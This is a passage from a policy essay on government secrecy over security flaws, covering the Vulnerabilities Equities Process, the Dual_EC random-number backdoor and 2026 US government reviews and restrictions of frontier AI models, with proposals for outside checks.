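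The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The first actual numbers came in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws the board had withheld in earlier years. If the 29 were 90% of new submissions, the board withheld only about three that year, and the ten older flaws would equal about three years of withholding at that rate. But the appendix doesn't include the total number of withheld flaws, so the board could also be withholding dozens every year. It also doesn't include how many of the disclosed flaws makers patched, because the agencies don't collect that number.

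Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or receives from a foreign partner under a similar promise, are exempt from the process and never reach a vote. Sellers generally want such an agreement when they hope to sell the same flaw to someone else. The exemption therefore covers the flaws most worth fixing, because other buyers are particularly likely to have them.

A president can also change the rules without Congress. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at New America, complained that the process was "policy not law". Senators introduced a bill that year to make it law, but Congress has since required only reports on how the process is working. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, could easily imagine a government reversing the default, so that agencies kept a flaw secret unless they had a reason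 to disclose it.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended keeping some software flaws secret but said the government had to guard them as carefully as the military guards its weapons. Six months earlier, the WannaCry ransomware had shut down hospital computers with the help of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit popular with criminals and spies.

AI will make the VEP harder to run. A committee can debate a few dozen flaws a year, but Anthropic alone was reporting about 21 a day to open-source projects, and an agency with a similar model could find as many. An annual review is also too slow when a new model can make a hidden flaw easy to find within months. And the process covers flaws that the government, its contractors or its foreign partners find, so it's unclear whether it would apply to a weakness that OpenAI finds and reports to the NSA.

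### Dual_EC and the NSA's two jobs

Cryptographers distrust the NSA partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator whose standard the agency influenced. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys that programs make from it.

Dual_EC, a random number generator, used two fixed values, P and Q. NIST published them in 2006 without explaining how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the values could have kept a secret number and used it to predict everything the generator would produce.

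In an example with small numbers, Q is 5, P is 10, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The generator has a hidden number, s, which starts at 4. It first outputs Qˢ, which is 5⁴, or 625, and leaves a remainder of 4. It then replaces s with Pˢ, which is 10⁴, or 10,000, and leaves a remainder of 18.

An outsider sees only the output, 4. But the designer made P by cubing Q (5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10), so the designer can cube the output too. Cubing 4 gives 64, which leaves 18, the new hidden number. From that, the designer can calculate the next output, 6, and every output after it.

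Anyone could find the secret number 3 in this example by trying a few possibilities. The real P and Q were points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knew a practical way to find the secret from them. The real generator also dropped 16 bits from each output, but the designer could recover them by trying about 65,000 combinations, which a computer can do quickly.

Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency kept the secret number, though the documents Snowden leaked persuaded most cryptographers that it had. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, found that an intruder had altered its firewalls' code. Researchers worked out that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another value,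 which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' private traffic through the same mechanism that suited the NSA's spying.

By contrast, cryptographers spent years suspecting that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s, but when academics rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, they learned that the suspicious-looking design choices made the cipher stronger. At the time, outsiders couldn't tell the NSA's good advice from its bad advice. They could have trusted P and Q more easily if the designers had used a published method to derive them from something the designers couldn't control, such as the digits of pi.

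The government's case for having one agency both break codes and protect government systems is mostly about expertise. People who break codes know which designs fail, and there are not enough of them to staff two agencies well. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Codebreakers in a combined agency can also pass what they learn directly to colleagues working on defense.

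A review group appointed by President Obama recommended in 2013 that the government move the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its defensive and codebreaking work more closely in 2016. Germany has had a separate civilian agency for defence since 1991. Separation would give defenders a boss who isn't also trying to read other people's messages, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because the defensive agency would still learn of a secret weakness only if the codebreakers decided to report it. An outside panel made a more modest suggestion in 2014, that NIST hire enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. That would have been enough to stop Dual_EC, because a competent outsider could see its faults.

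### Control over models in 2026

In June 2026 an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA a formal role in judging AI models too. Agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. Officials can therefore see a model before the companies in a programme like Glasswing do. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

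Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down for everyone. They stayed down from 12 June to 1 July. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the order partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak that an adversary might use.

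There was a reasonable argument for acting because, as an article in Lawfare acknowledged, if the safeguards on such a model failed, a hostile state could use it against fragile banks and power grids. But the article argued that export controls would fail anyway, since three years of restrictions on advanced chips had not stopped Chinese models from catching up. On one popular service for choosing between models, Chinese open-weight models had risen from under 2% of traffic to about 61% of the traffic among the top models. This rise shows that customers like the models, but it doesn't show that the chip restrictions caused their success.

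A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials' motive was to continue their feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the dispute is about how it should do so. Without a published standard for these decisions, outsiders can't tell whether blocking a release is a sensible precaution or a punishment.

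On 26 June, OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the government's request but without an order. Sam Altman announced the restriction as "bad news", and OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government had created licensing in practice, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models can't treat a request as optional. The think tank, a progressive critic of the president, conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

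The White House finished its framework for reviewing AI models by the start of August but kept it private, so most people can't read the rules companies now have to follow. According to sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open models, provides for logging who uses a model during the review, and divides the decision among several officials. In October, Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

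A lawsuit has revealed very little about the US government's secret framework for reviewing AI before release, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August and then sued. An early release of 132 pages disclosed almost nothing, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request, though it listed them in an index, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

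A Semafor column was not worried by this secrecy, arguing that officials hadn't yet worked out how to test models and so had little to hide. Seven pages without clear definitions would be consistent with that explanation. But a vague rule also gives officials more discretion than a detailed one, and gives companies less basis for challenging a decision.

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models in what amounted to "a secret regulatory regime". He approved of this as proactive, but didn't name the models, count them or explain what was wrong with them. Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, Barrett reported. If VandeHei is right, the secrecy prevents other developers from learning from the faults that officials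 found, and prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats competing companies alike.

### Who lacks early access

Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American organisations. Smaller firms can apply for verified access, but not always to the strongest tools. Anthropic has responded by expanding in stages. In June it announced that suppliers of essential services, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers would come next, and that it would include more organisations overseas.

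That leaves out many academics. Grubbs complained that the new limits on cryptography would hurt them and small firms most. Anthropic expects the limits to affect few sessions, but excluding academics also makes it harder for them to check everyone else's work. Shumow and Ferguson needed only a published standard and their own skill to expose the problem with Dual_EC. Someone who wants to test a replacement algorithm as thoroughly as the NSA can may soon also need a leading AI model.

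Volunteer maintainers have a different complaint, which is that the models also generate more security reports than they can handle. Reports that arrive more slowly and include a proposed patch would probably help a volunteer with two free evenings a week more than an account to use the models.

Foreign governments and banks are in the weakest position because both the company and the US government can refuse them access. The June order was aimed at foreign access, even by people working inside the United States. A bank in Frankfurt that relied on Mythos 5 to check its code would have lost the model overnight. A bank in Chicago would have lost it too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. If companies get better at checking nationality, the next order may affect only the bank in Frankfurt.

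US allies don't know whether the US government will admit them as trusted partners either. When Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't reply. Their silence is hard to interpret, since an ally that hopes for access could be denied it for complaining publicly.

The government has done more to widen access at home. The June executive order directed Homeland Security to make tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Private programmes tend to reach such organisations last. Whether they benefit depends on funding for staff to run the tools, which the order doesn't provide.

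### Ways to check without revealing the secret

Outsiders can check some things about a secret without learning it:

| Remedy | What outsiders could check | Tried by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An end date | Whether the holder published on time | Yes, for software flaws |
| An independent panel | How serious the secret is | Yes, for the lattice results |
| Published totals | How much the holder keeps back | Partly, by the US government and Anthropic |
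| Published admission criteria | Whether a refusal followed the rules | By Anthropic for verified users, not by the US government |
| Courts and legislators | Whether the holder obeyed the law | Yes, with modest results |

An end date for secrecy works only if it is hard to extend. American secrecy orders on patents expire after a year, but the government can renew them and usually does, and more than 5,000 are in force. The annual review under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) has the same weakness, because the board that withheld a flaw also reconsiders it. It would be better to publish automatically unless a second body agrees to a delay. For the encryption weaknesses announced in December, the companies could set one date for naming the algorithms, once they have replaced their own encryption in 2027, and another for releasing the method, when most other people have switched.

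The objection to an independent panel is that each additional person might leak the secret. If each of five experts has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. That seems acceptable for a weakness that dozens of officials and employees already know about. The expert group that reviewed Anthropic's lattice results published a useful judgement quickly, but members of a panel judging a government secret would need more protection. They should have fixed terms and the right to publish a dissent without technical details, so that nobody loses access for disagreeing.

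The government could easily improve its **published totals**. An aide to Ron Wyden, the senator who published the 2023 figures, told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how many votes in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) are unanimous or how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend. Publishing these numbers wouldn't help an attacker find a flaw. The law already requires public reports going back to 2018, but by early 2025 the government had released only one.

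The VEP board could also borrow Anthropic's method of publishing a hash for each undisclosed flaw. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a report by Sonatype, which sells software security tools, recommends reading such hashes together with the dates the details are due. If the government posted a hash when it withheld a flaw and the details when it disclosed it, anyone could see how long it had kept the flaw secret. An agency could leave a flaw off the list, so an inspector with access to the secret files would have to confirm that the list was complete. Rivals could also use the number of hashes to estimate roughly how many flaws the US government holds, but not where to look for them.

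The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed **published admission criteria** and independent assessment for the government's trusted partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, in Tech Policy Press, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but warns that White House discretion could become permanent by default. Publishing criteria does give a fake security firm something to imitate, but the risk is smaller if the criteria require things that are hard to fake, such as years of public work. Anthropic has published its own criteria without apparent serious harm.

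Criteria alone wouldn't catch favouritism, so someone would also have to see who applied and who was accepted. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election and refuses the other. Publishing the number of applicants, refusals and successful appeals, broken down by applicants' size and country, would expose an obvious pattern without naming anyone.

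**Courts** have sometimes forced the government to disclose secrets. A lawsuit made it release the VEP's original charter in 2016, and a judge in the Protect Democracy case could read the framework privately and order the release of any harmless parts. Courts are less useful against an order like the one in June, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, although companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. The shutdown also ended after 19 days, sooner than most lawsuits would have. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and court review, whatever law the government uses. Congress could also override a restriction.

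When a government requires permission to speak, American courts already require officials to decide quickly and a judge to be able to review a refusal promptly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether a model's files count as speech but would still build similar protections into any licensing system. Such protections would suit disputes over model releases, where a company can lose its lead if it has to wait a month, but releasing a model a month too early could do serious harm.

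Legislators can read classified material, and the congressional intelligence committees receive a fuller VEP report than the public does. Wyden sits on one of these committees, and his office says the report still isn't enough for proper oversight. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors, oversees GCHQ's equivalent of the VEP. An American inspector with similar powers could check individual decisions without making any flaws public, but would need cryptographers who don't depend on the NSA for their next job.
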